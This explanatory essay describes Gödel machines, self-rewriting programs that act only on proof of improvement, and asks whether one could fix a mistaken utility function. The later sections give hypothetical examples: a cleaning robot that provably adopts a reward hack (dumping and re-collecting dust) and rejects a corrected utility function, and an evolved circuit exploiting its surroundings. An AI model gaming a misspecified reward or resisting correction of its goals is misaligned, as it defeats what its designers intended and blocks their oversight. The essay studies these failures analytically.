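# Gödel machines: self-rewriting by proof and the commitment to an initial utility function

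## Background: utility functions, formal proofs and programs that rewrite themselves

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical computer program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. Improvement is judged by a utility function, a formal measure of success that the designers write into the program at the start. Every later rewrite has to score well by the version in force at the time. The designers also write in axioms, which are statements about logic, the program's hardware, its surroundings and its own code that the program takes as given.

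Designers can make a mistake in the utility function or the axioms, and every proof the machine found would then rest on the faulty part. It is not obvious whether the machine could find and repair such a mistake by itself, and answering this requires a few ideas from decision theory, logic and computing.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the expected utility of the choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

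Suppose a delivery robot can cut across a field. With probability 0.8 it arrives early, which its designers value at 10, and with probability 0.2 it gets stuck in mud, which they value at −5. The expected utility of the field is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The main road is certain to get the parcel there on time, which they value at 6, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes the field. If a wet week raises the chance of getting stuck to 0.3, the expected utility of the field drops to 5.5, and the robot takes the road.

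Now suppose the designers typed −1 where they meant −5. The wet-week figure for the field becomes 6.7, and the robot chooses the muddy field again. A robot that gets stuck more often than it predicted can correct its prediction, but getting stuck, however often, gives it no evidence that −1 should have been −5.

The typical utility function in Schmidhuber's paper is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

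u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the numerical reward the machine receives as input at time t, and T is the end of its lifetime. E is the expected value over the environment's possible reactions. Designers could use a different utility function, such as worst-case performance, provided they can write it down formally. Computation time also affects utility, since a machine that spends its lifetime searching for proofs collects little reward.

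### Axioms, proofs and what a proof guarantees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived by a rule from earlier statements in the list.

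Two axioms about the robot might be "if the battery is full, the robot can drive for ten hours" and "the battery is full". The rule known as modus ponens allows "B" to be added to the list whenever "A" and "if A then B" are both on it, so the third line of the proof is "the robot can drive for ten hours". A program can check this proof by comparing strings of symbols, without any information about what a battery is. Checking a proof also takes little computation, but finding one can take a great deal. Schmidhuber notes that a search through all proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the size of the target proof.

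Checking a proof takes little computation, but it doesn't test whether the premises are true of the real world. As Trinity College Dublin's *Formal systems* points out, a formal system does not include an interpretation, an account of what its symbols stand for. If the real battery lasts six hours, the checker still accepts the three-line proof.

Logicians therefore distinguish consistency from soundness. An axiom system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it never proves anything false, according to a page on logic from the University of Notre Dame. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound, as the robot's axioms are: they lead to no contradiction, yet they prove something false. Proving theorems can expose a contradiction, but someone has to compare the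 theorems with the world to discover that a consistent axiom is false.

An inconsistent system fails more drastically, because it proves every statement. Suppose it proves both "the battery is full" and "the battery is not full". From the first, we can derive "the battery is full or this rewrite is an improvement", since an "or" statement needs only one true half. The second rules out the half about the battery, which leaves a proof that the rewrite is an improvement. The same steps work for any rewrite, so a machine that acts on proofs could adopt a harmful one. A bad rule of inference can do as much damage as bad axioms. The Notre Dame page gives the example of an invented connective, "tonk", with one rule that leads from p to "p tonk q" and another that leads from "p tonk q" to q, so that any statement can be derived from any other.

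Gödel's two incompleteness theorems limit what formal systems can prove. By the first theorem, any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. By the second, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Both results are relative to a particular system. A statement that one system cannot prove is provable in another (trivially, in one that takes the statement as an axiom), and mathematicians can establish the consistency of many systems by arguments from outside them. But a system enlarged with a new axiom still has undecided statements of its own, and no further enlargement removes them all.

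A machine that requires proof will therefore miss some rewrites that would help it. Schmidhuber accepts this and says that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". However, people who hold further axioms, or who accept evidence short of proof, may well recognize an improvement that the machine cannot prove from its own axioms. Gödel's second theorem implies that the machine cannot use its axioms to prove that they are consistent, if they are. Löb's theorem, which is closely related, makes it hard for such a machine to prove that a rewritten version of itself can be trusted.

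### Programs that read and edit their own code

Computers store instructions in memory as numbers, like any other data. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) presents a small programming language designed for a learning program. In this language, 0 stands for addition, 1 for subtraction and 2 for multiplication. The sequence 1 4 2 6 makes the machine subtract the number in cell 2 from the number in cell 4 and put the result in cell 6. Changing the leading 1 to a 0 turns the subtraction into an addition. A program that can write to the cells holding its own instructions can therefore edit itself.

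Treating instructions as numbers goes back to Gödel. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber describes how Gödel coded axioms, theorems and the operations that produce theorems as whole numbers, which let him construct statements about proving other statements.

A program that reasons about itself needs a complete description of itself, and this seems to start a regress, because the description must contain the description, and so on. There is a standard way out. Consider this instruction:

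Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A finite instruction can reproduce its own text by using the same phrase twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as material to copy. Programmers use this principle to write programs that print their own source code. Schmidhuber relies on the existence of such programs when he lets the Gödel machine's initial software contain a full description of the hardware and of itself.

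A program with access to its own code can estimate how long one of its subroutines takes, write a faster version and replace the original. It can also replace the code that writes and approves changes. All later changes then come from a different process from the one its designers wrote.

### Meeting a goal and writing it down correctly

A company wants its telephone staff to solve customers' problems. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager sets a target of calls finished per hour. One employee finishes eight calls an hour and solves seven problems. Another learns to transfer difficult callers to other departments, and finishes twenty calls an hour but solves only three problems. The second employee scores far better on the target, and a training course that taught this method to other staff would raise their scores too.

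The second employee pursues the stated goal very well, but the goal itself is flawed. "Calls finished" is the initial utility function, which the designers actually wrote, and "problems solved" is the intended utility function, which they would have written had they made no mistake. When the two diverge, as they do in this office, getting better at the first can worsen results on the second. AI researchers call this divergence goal misspecification.

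A formal reward can easily differ from what a machine's designers care about. A sample axiom in Schmidhuber's paper raises the machine's total reward by 3 whenever two particular bits of its memory, which only outside input can change, both equal 1. The axiom refers only to the bits, so the designers must make sure that those bits turn to 1 when, and only when, something they care about has happened. No proof inside the machine can establish what they care about unless they have found a way to write that down too.

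Finally, suppose the company lets staff change any procedure, including the target, but only after showing that the change will increase the number of calls finished per hour. An employee proposes counting solved problems instead. This would lower the number of calls finished per hour, so the rule blocks it.

### From Good's speculation to learners that undo their changes

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than the Gödel machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) suggested educating an intelligent machine, teaching it how it is built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to build its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

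The better-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also noted that the "principle of rationality" had come to mean maximizing expected utility, and added that one must allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. But he offered no blueprint, and did not say how a machine would establish that one design is better than another, or by whose measure. Schmidhuber says in his lecture that Gödel machines formalize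 Good's remarks "in a certain sense", and much of what they add is a formal test for "better".

Before he turned to proofs, Schmidhuber spent years on programs that changed themselves by trial and error. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) lists work on self-referential learning from 1987 onwards. The success-story algorithm, which he, Zhao and Wiering described in detail in 1997, protects a self-modifying learner from its own harmful changes. Before each change to its policy (the stored values that determine what it does next), the learner saves the old values. From time to time, it compares its average reward per time step since the latest change still in force with its average since the previous surviving change, or since it started if there was none. If the first average is not higher, the learner restores the values it saved before the latest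 change and repeats the comparison one change further back.

Suppose a learner had collected 60 units of reward by step 600, when it made its only change, and has 120 units at step 1,000. It has earned 0.15 units per step since the change (60 units in 400 steps), against 0.12 over its whole life, so it keeps the change. If it had only 90 units at step 1,000, the rates would be 0.075 and 0.09, and it would undo the change. Because the average since a change runs up to the present, an early change also gets credit for later changes it made possible.

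The method worked on the problems its inventors tried. On a sequence of navigation tasks, a learner using the algorithm ended with 61 policy modifications in force and needed about 1.05 million steps in total. Without the algorithm, the same learner accumulated 377 modifications and needed 1.67 million steps. In another experiment, a learner had to compute increasingly complex formulas, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. It modified itself roughly 500,000 times, and about 200 modifications were still in force at the end.

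That learner could influence a good deal, including when it was next evaluated, because one of its instructions postponed the check until a chosen number of further rewards had come in. It could not change the criterion, which was reward per unit of time, or the procedure that restored old values. The algorithm could therefore reverse a change that lowered reward, but if the reward had been something like calls finished per hour, it would have kept exactly the wrong changes.

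Schmidhuber had a different objection to his own method, which was that it measures usefulness only after the fact and does not necessarily favour the best changes. A machine with a single life also has no time to try every possible behaviour, and a proof can sometimes predict the result of a test much faster than running the test. The Gödel machine therefore requires a proof that a change is useful before making it. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the approval procedure and the utility function, as long as each rewrite is provably better by the utility function in force at the time. The company's rule had the same form, and both raise the question of how a standard can be corrected if it must approve every change.

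## Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: how a proof permits a rewrite

A Gödel machine keeps the code that approves rewrites in the same memory as everything else, and a rewrite may replace that code. Nothing outside the machine enforces the rule for making changes. Most of Schmidhuber's report, whose fifth version dates from December 2006, explains how a program can reason about itself, including the code that approves rewrites, and still accept only valid proofs.

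### The machine before its first rewrite

Schmidhuber assumes an ordinary computer that runs for a single life of T time steps. The designers need not know T. The complete contents of the machine at step t form a string of bits, s(t), and at each step the hardware performs one elementary operation on it. A function F, which stands for the hardware, gives each new string from the previous one and the previous state of the environment:

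s(t) = F( s(t − 1), Env(t − 1) )

A rewrite of the software changes the string but leaves F alone.

Within s, *time* is a clot that the hardware advances, x receives inputs only when a program requests them, y holds outputs such as motor signals, and p is the software. At the start, p(1) contains a problem solver, e(1), which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which contains the axiom system A. The solver e(1) can be any existing method, even a poor one. In the delivery robot, e(1) would choose between the field and the road while the proof searcher ran alongside it, looking for provable improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself.

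The machine's goal at any moment is to maximize utility from then on. If the utility function u is total expected reward, it counts only rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life. Some actions can prolong that life, which raises utility whenever the later rewards are positive. The expected value depends on μ, the probabilities with which the environment reacts to the machine. Designers may not know μ, so they specify a set M of candidates and assume that μ is one of them.

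Schmidhuber applies this framework to quite different tasks. A machine that has to find the shortest round trip through a network gets a single reward at time T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far (or 0 if there is none). A machine that has to settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, gets a reward of 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify a proof or disproof. A robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots gets a reward proportional to how long it lasts. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), a later journal version of the design, calls the utility function "user-defined", and no part of the initial software assesses the user's choice.

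### What the axioms cover

The searcher can prove only what follows from A and from its observations. Schmidhuber sorts the axioms into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each part of s changes from one step to the next | The number that marks the current instruction goes up by one, unless a jump is due |
| Reward | What instructions and actions cost, and what certain inputs are worth | A robot incurs a penalty when it bumps into an obstacle |
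| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | Some computable probability distribution governs the inputs |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and operations on bits | The standard axioms of probability theory |
| Initial state | The contents of the machine at step 1, including its software | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Utility is the total expected reward |

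The designers have a great deal of freedom in choosing the environment axioms. At one extreme, M contains every distribution that a computer could calculate from the history so far, and the machine has to narrow this down from its inputs. At the other, the axioms describe a completely predictable environment. A wider M is more likely to include the true distribution, but it makes proofs that a particular rewrite is useful longer and harder to find.

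A Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself, but the proven statement can be about probabilities, so the machine can act without being certain of what will happen. In one of Schmidhuber's sample theorems, if the machine's memory and inputs show certain patterns, then under every distribution in M there is some step within the next 15,597 at which another pattern will appear among the inputs with probability above 0.998.

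### From a candidate program to a rewrite

The searcher looks for proofs by running programs called proof techniques, each of which can output a proof. A short program with a loop can print a very long proof, so a long proof with some regularity need not be hard to find. A proof technique may read any part of s, including the latest inputs and the code of the searcher that is running it. It can write to a scratch area, a string called *proof*, and a string called *switchprog*, which holds the candidate program that would carry out the rewrite.

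Suppose the searcher looks up old theorems by reading through a whole list, and a proof technique has written a faster lookup routine in the scratch area, along with a few instructions for installing it. The instruction set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog, but the copied code cannot run yet.

The technique then has to prove that the faster routine is worth having. The instruction get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof, perhaps one about how many steps it takes to read from memory. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to the mth and nth theorems and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those two theorems, the machine interrupts the technique. delete-theorem(m) removes the mth theorem to free memory, so later steps cannot refer to that theorem. The shorter conference version, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement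 Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005), omits the delete instruction.

The machine adds observations to a proof by calling state2theorem(m, n), which reads bits m to n of its current state and records them as a theorem with a timestamp. A call at step 7,770,000 might produce the theorem that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555, because reading takes time. The instruction has no effect for parts of memory that change when read. With state2theorem, the machine can use what its inputs reveal about the environment, and it can run a program to learn the result instead of deducing it. But the theorems describe only the values of the bits, not what the designers meant them to record.

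No instruction outside Schmidhuber's list of six can alter the proof, so an invalid step never gets in, and the machine has no need to verify the finished proof again. The remaining instruction, check(), looks at the last line of the proof to see whether it is a target theorem, which has this form:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

Switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at step t₁, the machine runs switchprog; otherwise it continues its present program, which includes searching for other candidates. The two sides of the inequality describe the same machine at t₁, differing only in that bit. The inequality holds if switching at t₁ brings more expected utility than continuing.

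The step t₁ has to lie in the future because checking and switching take time. When check() finds a target theorem, it determines whether it can still set switchbit before t₁. If it is too late, the instruction ends and nothing changes, even if the proof is correct. If there is time, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and transfers control to switchprog. There is no other way to set switchbit or start switchprog. Once switchprog is running, it can overwrite the problem solver, the searcher, the axioms and check() itself. Unlike the success-story algorithm, the Gödel machine has no built-in procedure for undoing a rewrite, so all its protection against a bad one has to come before the switch.

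The machine can prove a target theorem without calculating how much reward it would get from switching or from not switching. If a change doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install, it may be easy to prove that switching is better. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8.00 pm and knows the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it sets off, and it can leave its plans for tomorrow unchanged.

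The supermarket example uses a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not lower expected utility. Unlike the strict version, which requires a provable gain, this allows rewrites that leave expected utility unchanged. Such rewrites could still affect something that the designers care about but left out of u.

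The possible rewrites vary widely. The machine might only change how it divides processor time between e and the searcher. It might alter e so that it carries out experiments, if the expected value of the information exceeds that of the resources they use. It might add to its axioms, or replace them with theorems that follow from them, so that it doesn't have to derive these again. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

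### The global optimality theorem

The Gödel machine accepts the first rewrite it can prove is better than carrying on with its current program. Schmidhuber argues that this doesn't make it settle for a poor rewrite, because "carrying on", the right-hand side of the target theorem, includes everything the searcher would find later.

Take a machine that has 10,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per 100 steps. Its searcher has found a program that takes 50 steps to install and then earns 2 units per 100 steps, but deletes the searcher. Switching would earn 199 units, compared with 100 if the machine never changed. Suppose, however, that the searcher, if left running, will find a program within 1,000 steps that earns 5 units per 100 steps and takes no time to install. Not switching would then earn at least 10 + 450 = 460 units. The target theorem is false for this candidate, so a machine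 with sound axioms cannot prove it.

Suppose instead that the candidate leaves the searcher in place. The machine earns nothing for 50 steps, 20 units over the next 1,000, and 447.5 units over the last 8,950, when it has the better program. The total is 467.5 units, which is more than 460, so the machine does better by switching now and switching again later.

Schmidhuber states the general result as his global optimality theorem. It applies to any utility function that can be written down formally, provided that A is consistent. If the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, then starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

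The proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, which are to run the current switchprog or to keep searching. The utility of continuing to search already accounts for every alternative the searcher might produce later, possibly infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were better, the machine could not have proved that switching now is better, provided A is consistent. With the relaxed target theorem, the same argument shows that switching now is at least as good as waiting.

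"Globally optimal" is therefore a narrower description than it sounds. The machine compares switching with what its own searcher would achieve, not with the best program that could exist. If the searcher in the example needed 20,000 steps to find the better program, it would run out of time, so not switching would be worth only 100 units and the candidate that deletes the searcher would qualify. Schmidhuber acknowledges this limit when he describes the result as relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy.

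People asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, since the target theorem seems to cover only the first. He replied that the utility of switching includes everything that happens after the switch, so the machine can prove a target theorem only if the rewrite is still good given all the further rewrites it leads to. For the same reason, he sees no need for separate, higher levels of proofs about how the machine improves its way of improving. But a single proof then has to establish the value of a successor that may rewrite itself based on its own proofs, and Löb's theorem makes it hard in general to trust such a successor.

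A successor may also have no proof searcher. If repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher. Schmidhuber calls such environments "uninteresting" and expects that in many cases the machine will only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs. Once the searcher is gone, the machine can no longer justify any rewrite by proof, whatever it observes afterwards.

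The heading above the theorem in Schmidhuber's report contains the condition "given u and A encoded in p". The theorem therefore applies whether or not the utility function u is what the designers intended and the axioms A are true. For the robot whose designers typed −1 where they meant −5, a rewrite that made it choose the muddy field more quickly could be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. The theorem does require A to be consistent, but this is a weak condition that even the false axioms about the robot's battery met.

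### How the searcher finds proofs

The optimality theorem holds for any proof searcher the designers install, however long the search takes. Schmidhuber proposes one called Bias-Optimal Proof Search, which adapts the computer scientist Leonid Levin's universal search method.

The designers first assign a probability P(w) to every proof technique w. In a language with K instructions, they could use 1/K for a technique of one instruction, 1/K² for a technique of two, and so on, which gives shorter techniques higher probabilities. The machine then searches in phases. In phase i, it runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 1/2ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. If a technique doesn't lead to a rewrite, the machine undoes that technique's scratch work and tries the next one.

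Suppose a technique with probability 1/8 needs 100 steps to prove a target theorem. In phase 9 it gets 512/8 = 64 steps, which is too few. In phase 10 it gets 1,024/8 = 128 steps and succeeds. The techniques in phase i can use at most 2ⁱ steps in total, because their probabilities sum to at most 1. The first ten phases therefore take at most 2,046 steps, not counting the time spent undoing scratch work, compared with 100 steps if the machine had run only the right technique from the start.

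If a technique w can produce a proof in f steps, the search finds one in at most a fixed multiple of f/P(w) steps. This is written O(f), a notation that describes how running time grows as problems get harder and ignores constant factors such as 1/P(w), which does not depend on how hard the proof is. The search therefore has the best possible order of growth.

But the constant can be enormous. With ten instructions to choose from, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If it needs 100 steps, the search gives it enough time only once 2ⁱ reaches 10²². At a billion steps per second, a phase of that size could last more than 300,000 years.

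Schmidhuber's remedy is to let the machine improve its own searcher. The utility function counts every step, including those that O() notation ignores, so a rewrite that reduces the constant can satisfy the target theorem. If the first rewrite leaves the searcher unchanged, the machine can also reuse the proof technique that worked. It spends half of its later search time on techniques that begin with the successful one and half on new techniques, which may call the old one as a subroutine.

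None of this helps with the first target theorem, which the original searcher has to prove. The designers can shorten that search by adding useful theorems to A so that the machine doesn't have to derive them, and Schmidhuber ends his report by asking which theorems these should be. For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem can be proved. The machine then runs its initial problem solver throughout its lifetime and loses the time it spends searching.

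### Comparison with Hutter's AIXI(t,l)

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed agents that rely on proof search. His theoretical agent AIXI predicts its surroundings with a weighted mixture of many possible environments and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. It generally needs unlimited computing power. A bounded version, AIXI(t,l), considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle.

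Before it interacts with anything, AIXI(t,l) examines every proof up to length L to find programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. In each later cycle, it runs all of these programs and performs the action of the one with the highest estimate. The setup takes time proportional to L × 2ᴸ, and each cycle takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ. Even with l = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there could be about 10³⁰ programs to run in each cycle.

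For Schmidhuber, the main difference is that the prover in AIXI(t,l) is fixed. However much the agent learns about its environment, it cannot replace its proof search with a better one, and he says this typically slows it by a constant factor far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In a Gödel machine, the prover is ordinary software that the machine can rewrite. AIXI(t,l) could even serve as the initial problem solver, and Schmidhuber describes a case in which the machine would soon drop it. If the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, a short proof may be enough to show that the machine should interrupt AIXI(t,l)'s setup, which yields no reward, and start pressing.

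He makes a related point about HSEARCH, Hutter's method for well-defined problems such as finding the prime factors of a number. HSEARCH looks for programs that provably give the right answer for every input, together with a provable limit on their running time, and it spends most of its time running the one with the best limit so far. Apart from an additive constant, which may be huge, it is almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem. But it proves that a program works for all numbers even when the user wants to factor only one. A Gödel machine needs to prove only what matters for u. The designers can choose any u they can formalize, while AIXI(t,l) always maximizes expected reward.

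The fixed prover does have an advantage. Hutter can state how long AIXI(t,l) takes to set up and to act, but nobody can say in general when, or whether, a Gödel machine will find its first target theorem. AIXI(t,l)'s designers also know which test a program will have to pass at any time while the agent runs. A Gödel machine's designers know this only until the first rewrite, and after that they depend on what the machine proved beforehand.

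### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

The most detailed attempt to build a Gödel machine came from Schmidhuber's group. He and Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher there, described it in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a short paper in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). The abstract mentions a "first Gödel Machine implementation", but the paper calls the full machine an "ongoing effort". They had a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a programming language in which code can inspect and change itself.

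Writing code exposed gaps in the original specification. The 2003 utility function sums rewards over future time steps but does not specify how a program should represent its own future. The target theorem includes switchbit but does not specify how it relates to switchprog. The specification also left unclear how the machine should store its lifetime, its reward function and its model of the environment within s.

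Steunebrink and Schmidhuber dealt with all three problems by using continuations. A continuation is a description of what a program will do next, for example "run A, then run C if B is true and D if it is not". In their revised utility function, u(s, c), the machine is in state s and is about to run the continuation c. The utility is the expected reward in s plus the expected utility of the state and continuation that follow the next instruction. The machine repeats this calculation, instruction by instruction, until there is nothing left to run, so the formula no longer needs T. The revised target theorem compares two continuations from the same state:

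u( s, {wait until t, then run switchprog} ) > u( s, {run the scheduler} )

The scheduler alternates between the problem solver and the searcher, so the right-hand side still means carrying on as usual. The model of the environment comes from the state under evaluation, since actions can change what the machine knows. The utility function, however, must always come from the machine doing the evaluating. Otherwise, a candidate could be justified by its own utility function.

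The "family" in the title refers to machines that search for a target theorem in different ways. One kind writes a candidate, copies its own state and runs both continuations on the copy until it settles the inequality or runs out of time. Another kind works from the axioms, as in the 2003 design, and generates theorems until one matches the target. Hybrids are also possible.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver is "always harmless". Until the first rewrite, the searcher only takes a share of the processing time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. They qualify this claim by warning that a machine with a badly chosen utility function may turn itself into a poor program.

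The two continued the work in a 2012 book chapter, and by the following year Steunebrink had a system called Sleight. He described it to Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). Sleight translates programs from the language Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine whose internal registers they can read and modify, so a process can change its own source code while running. According to Steunebrink, a process can easily cripple itself this way but cannot crash the virtual machine.

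Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of letting a system inspect and modify itself at any time "can be considered solved". A machine that may adjust its registers only at 2.00 every night has full access to itself but cannot choose when to use it. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt a process between any two of them, which gives it about 50 million opportunities a second to do so on an average desktop computer. It normally pauses a process to inspect it. It can also let the process continue, but then a program inspecting itself keeps changing what it is inspecting.

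Other parts of the Gödel machine remained unfinished. Steunebrink was still working on how to encode the system's semantics, an exact account of what its instructions do, within a program that the system runs. He said the semantics were extremely simple, but he saw possible theoretical obstacles, including Löb's theorem. He also did not know how well automated theorem provers would work. They normally rely on the subject of the proof staying the same while they run. In a Gödel machine, they would have to prove statements about running code that has limited resources and contains the prover. Nothing in the interview suggests that Sleight had proved a target theorem or rewritten itself because of one.

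Steunebrink also doubted that developers could start a Gödel machine and just wait for results. He thought they might have to spend a lot of time interacting with their systems, testing them from time to time and correcting them where necessary, much as people do when they bring up children. The original design gives people no way to make such corrections except through the inputs and rewards they supply.

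As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full implementation of a Gödel machine. Steunebrink has since worked on other designs. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outline Holon, a system that reasons about a whole from the properties of its parts and combines symbolic with numerical methods. They still want a system to reason about itself to determine whether a desired property will be preserved.

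### What stronger provers would change

Automated provers are far more capable in 2026 than they were when Steunebrink gave his interview, and a Gödel machine could use one. Schmidhuber's theorem allows any initial searcher, and a good prover is in effect a better way of assigning probabilities to proof techniques. If it gives the right technique a probability of 1 in 1,000, where the crude rule gave it 1 in 10²⁰, the constant factor in the search becomes 10¹⁷ times smaller. The prover wouldn't have to be right most of the time, because apply-rule accepts only valid steps.

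A large neural network that guesses good proofs would itself be hard to reason about. The target theorem compares switching with what the present searcher would achieve if it carried on, so the machine has to reason about the searcher's future behaviour. This is easier when the searcher is a short program that tries techniques in a fixed order than when it is a network with billions of parameters, all of which the initial-state axioms would have to describe. A prover might therefore do very well on number theory and still be unable to show that replacing part of itself would be worthwhile. The machine could still find simpler proofs, for example that changing e while leaving the searcher alone would bring in more reward.

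Better search does not make more statements provable, either. If a target theorem does not follow from A, a faster prover won't find a proof of it, and this includes the statements about its own reliability that Löb's theorem shows it cannot prove. Somebody also has to write accurate axioms for a real processor and a real environment before the search can begin. A prover could help to expose contradictions among those axioms, but it could not detect the robot's mistyped −1, and a faster one would only prove sooner that the robot should cross the field.

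## When the utility function is wrong

The delivery robot heads for the muddy field because the mistyped −1 is part of the utility function it uses to judge every plan, including plans to rewrite itself. But a Gödel machine keeps its utility function in the same memory as the rest of its software, and a rewrite can replace it. Whether the machine could repair its own utility function this way depends on the conditions Schmidhuber sets for such a rewrite.

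### The rule for changing the utility function

Schmidhuber's report lists eight kinds of self-improvement that a Gödel machine might carry out. One is changing the utility function or the target theorem, as long as the new versions are "provably better according to the old ones".

This needs no extra mechanism. Both sides of the target theorem use the current utility function, so a program that would install a new function must still be proved better by the old one. The machine could also replace the requirement of proof with something looser, such as a statistical test, if it first proved that the looser rule would bring more utility by the current function.

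Schmidhuber offers the rule as protection. People often asked him whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that makes unfounded promises of big rewards, and he answered that it would first have to prove the switch useful by its present function. For example, a bogus function might award a million points a second whatever the machine does. A machine that scored each option by the function it would have afterwards would install it immediately, and would then have no reason to do anything else. A Gödel machine evaluates the switch by its present function, and it can't prove that a future spent idle would be an improvement.

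Some later accounts make the utility function more rigid than Schmidhuber did. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which argues that its own scheme for self-improvement is equivalent to a Gödel machine, treats the axioms and the utility function as "read-only data" that someone supplies from outside. A machine built that way could not alter its utility function, whereas the 2003 rule lets a machine rewrite the whole function as long as the result scores better under the version it replaces.

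### A robot that collects dust

Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot want clean floors, but the utility function they write counts the grams of dust the robot collects. The robot has 100 hours left to run. It collects 1 gram an hour by cleaning normally, but it could collect 5 grams an hour by emptying its bin onto the floor and collecting the same dust again.

The robot does not use this trick yet. If it continues with its current program, its searcher will find the trick after five hours, so continuing is worth 5 + 95 × 5 = 480 grams. The table compares this with three rewrites the robot could make now.

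| Option | What the robot would do | Value by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Clean normally for 5 hours, then use the trick | 480 |
| Adopt the trick now | Empty the bin and collect the dust again for 100 hours | 500 |
| Install the intended function | Keep the floors clean, partly by shutting windows so that less dust comes in | 90 |
| Install a bogus function | Stand still | 0 |

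Since 500 is greater than 480, the target theorem for adopting the trick is true, and the robot can rewrite itself once it finds a proof. The target theorem for installing the intended function is that 90 is greater than 480, which is false, so a robot with sound axioms cannot prove it. Even without the trick, the robot would turn down the intended function, because carrying on would be worth 100 grams, which is still more than 90.

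The rule that rejects the bogus function therefore also rejects the repair. Both score less than 480, and the comparison ignores how close a function comes to what the designers wanted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", meaning that a change needs a proof to be accepted. The paper lists reward hacking, in which agents exploit a badly specified reward, as a separate line of research. The robot's case involves both, because the proof certifies a reward hack.

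Machines have produced solutions of this sort without proofs. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

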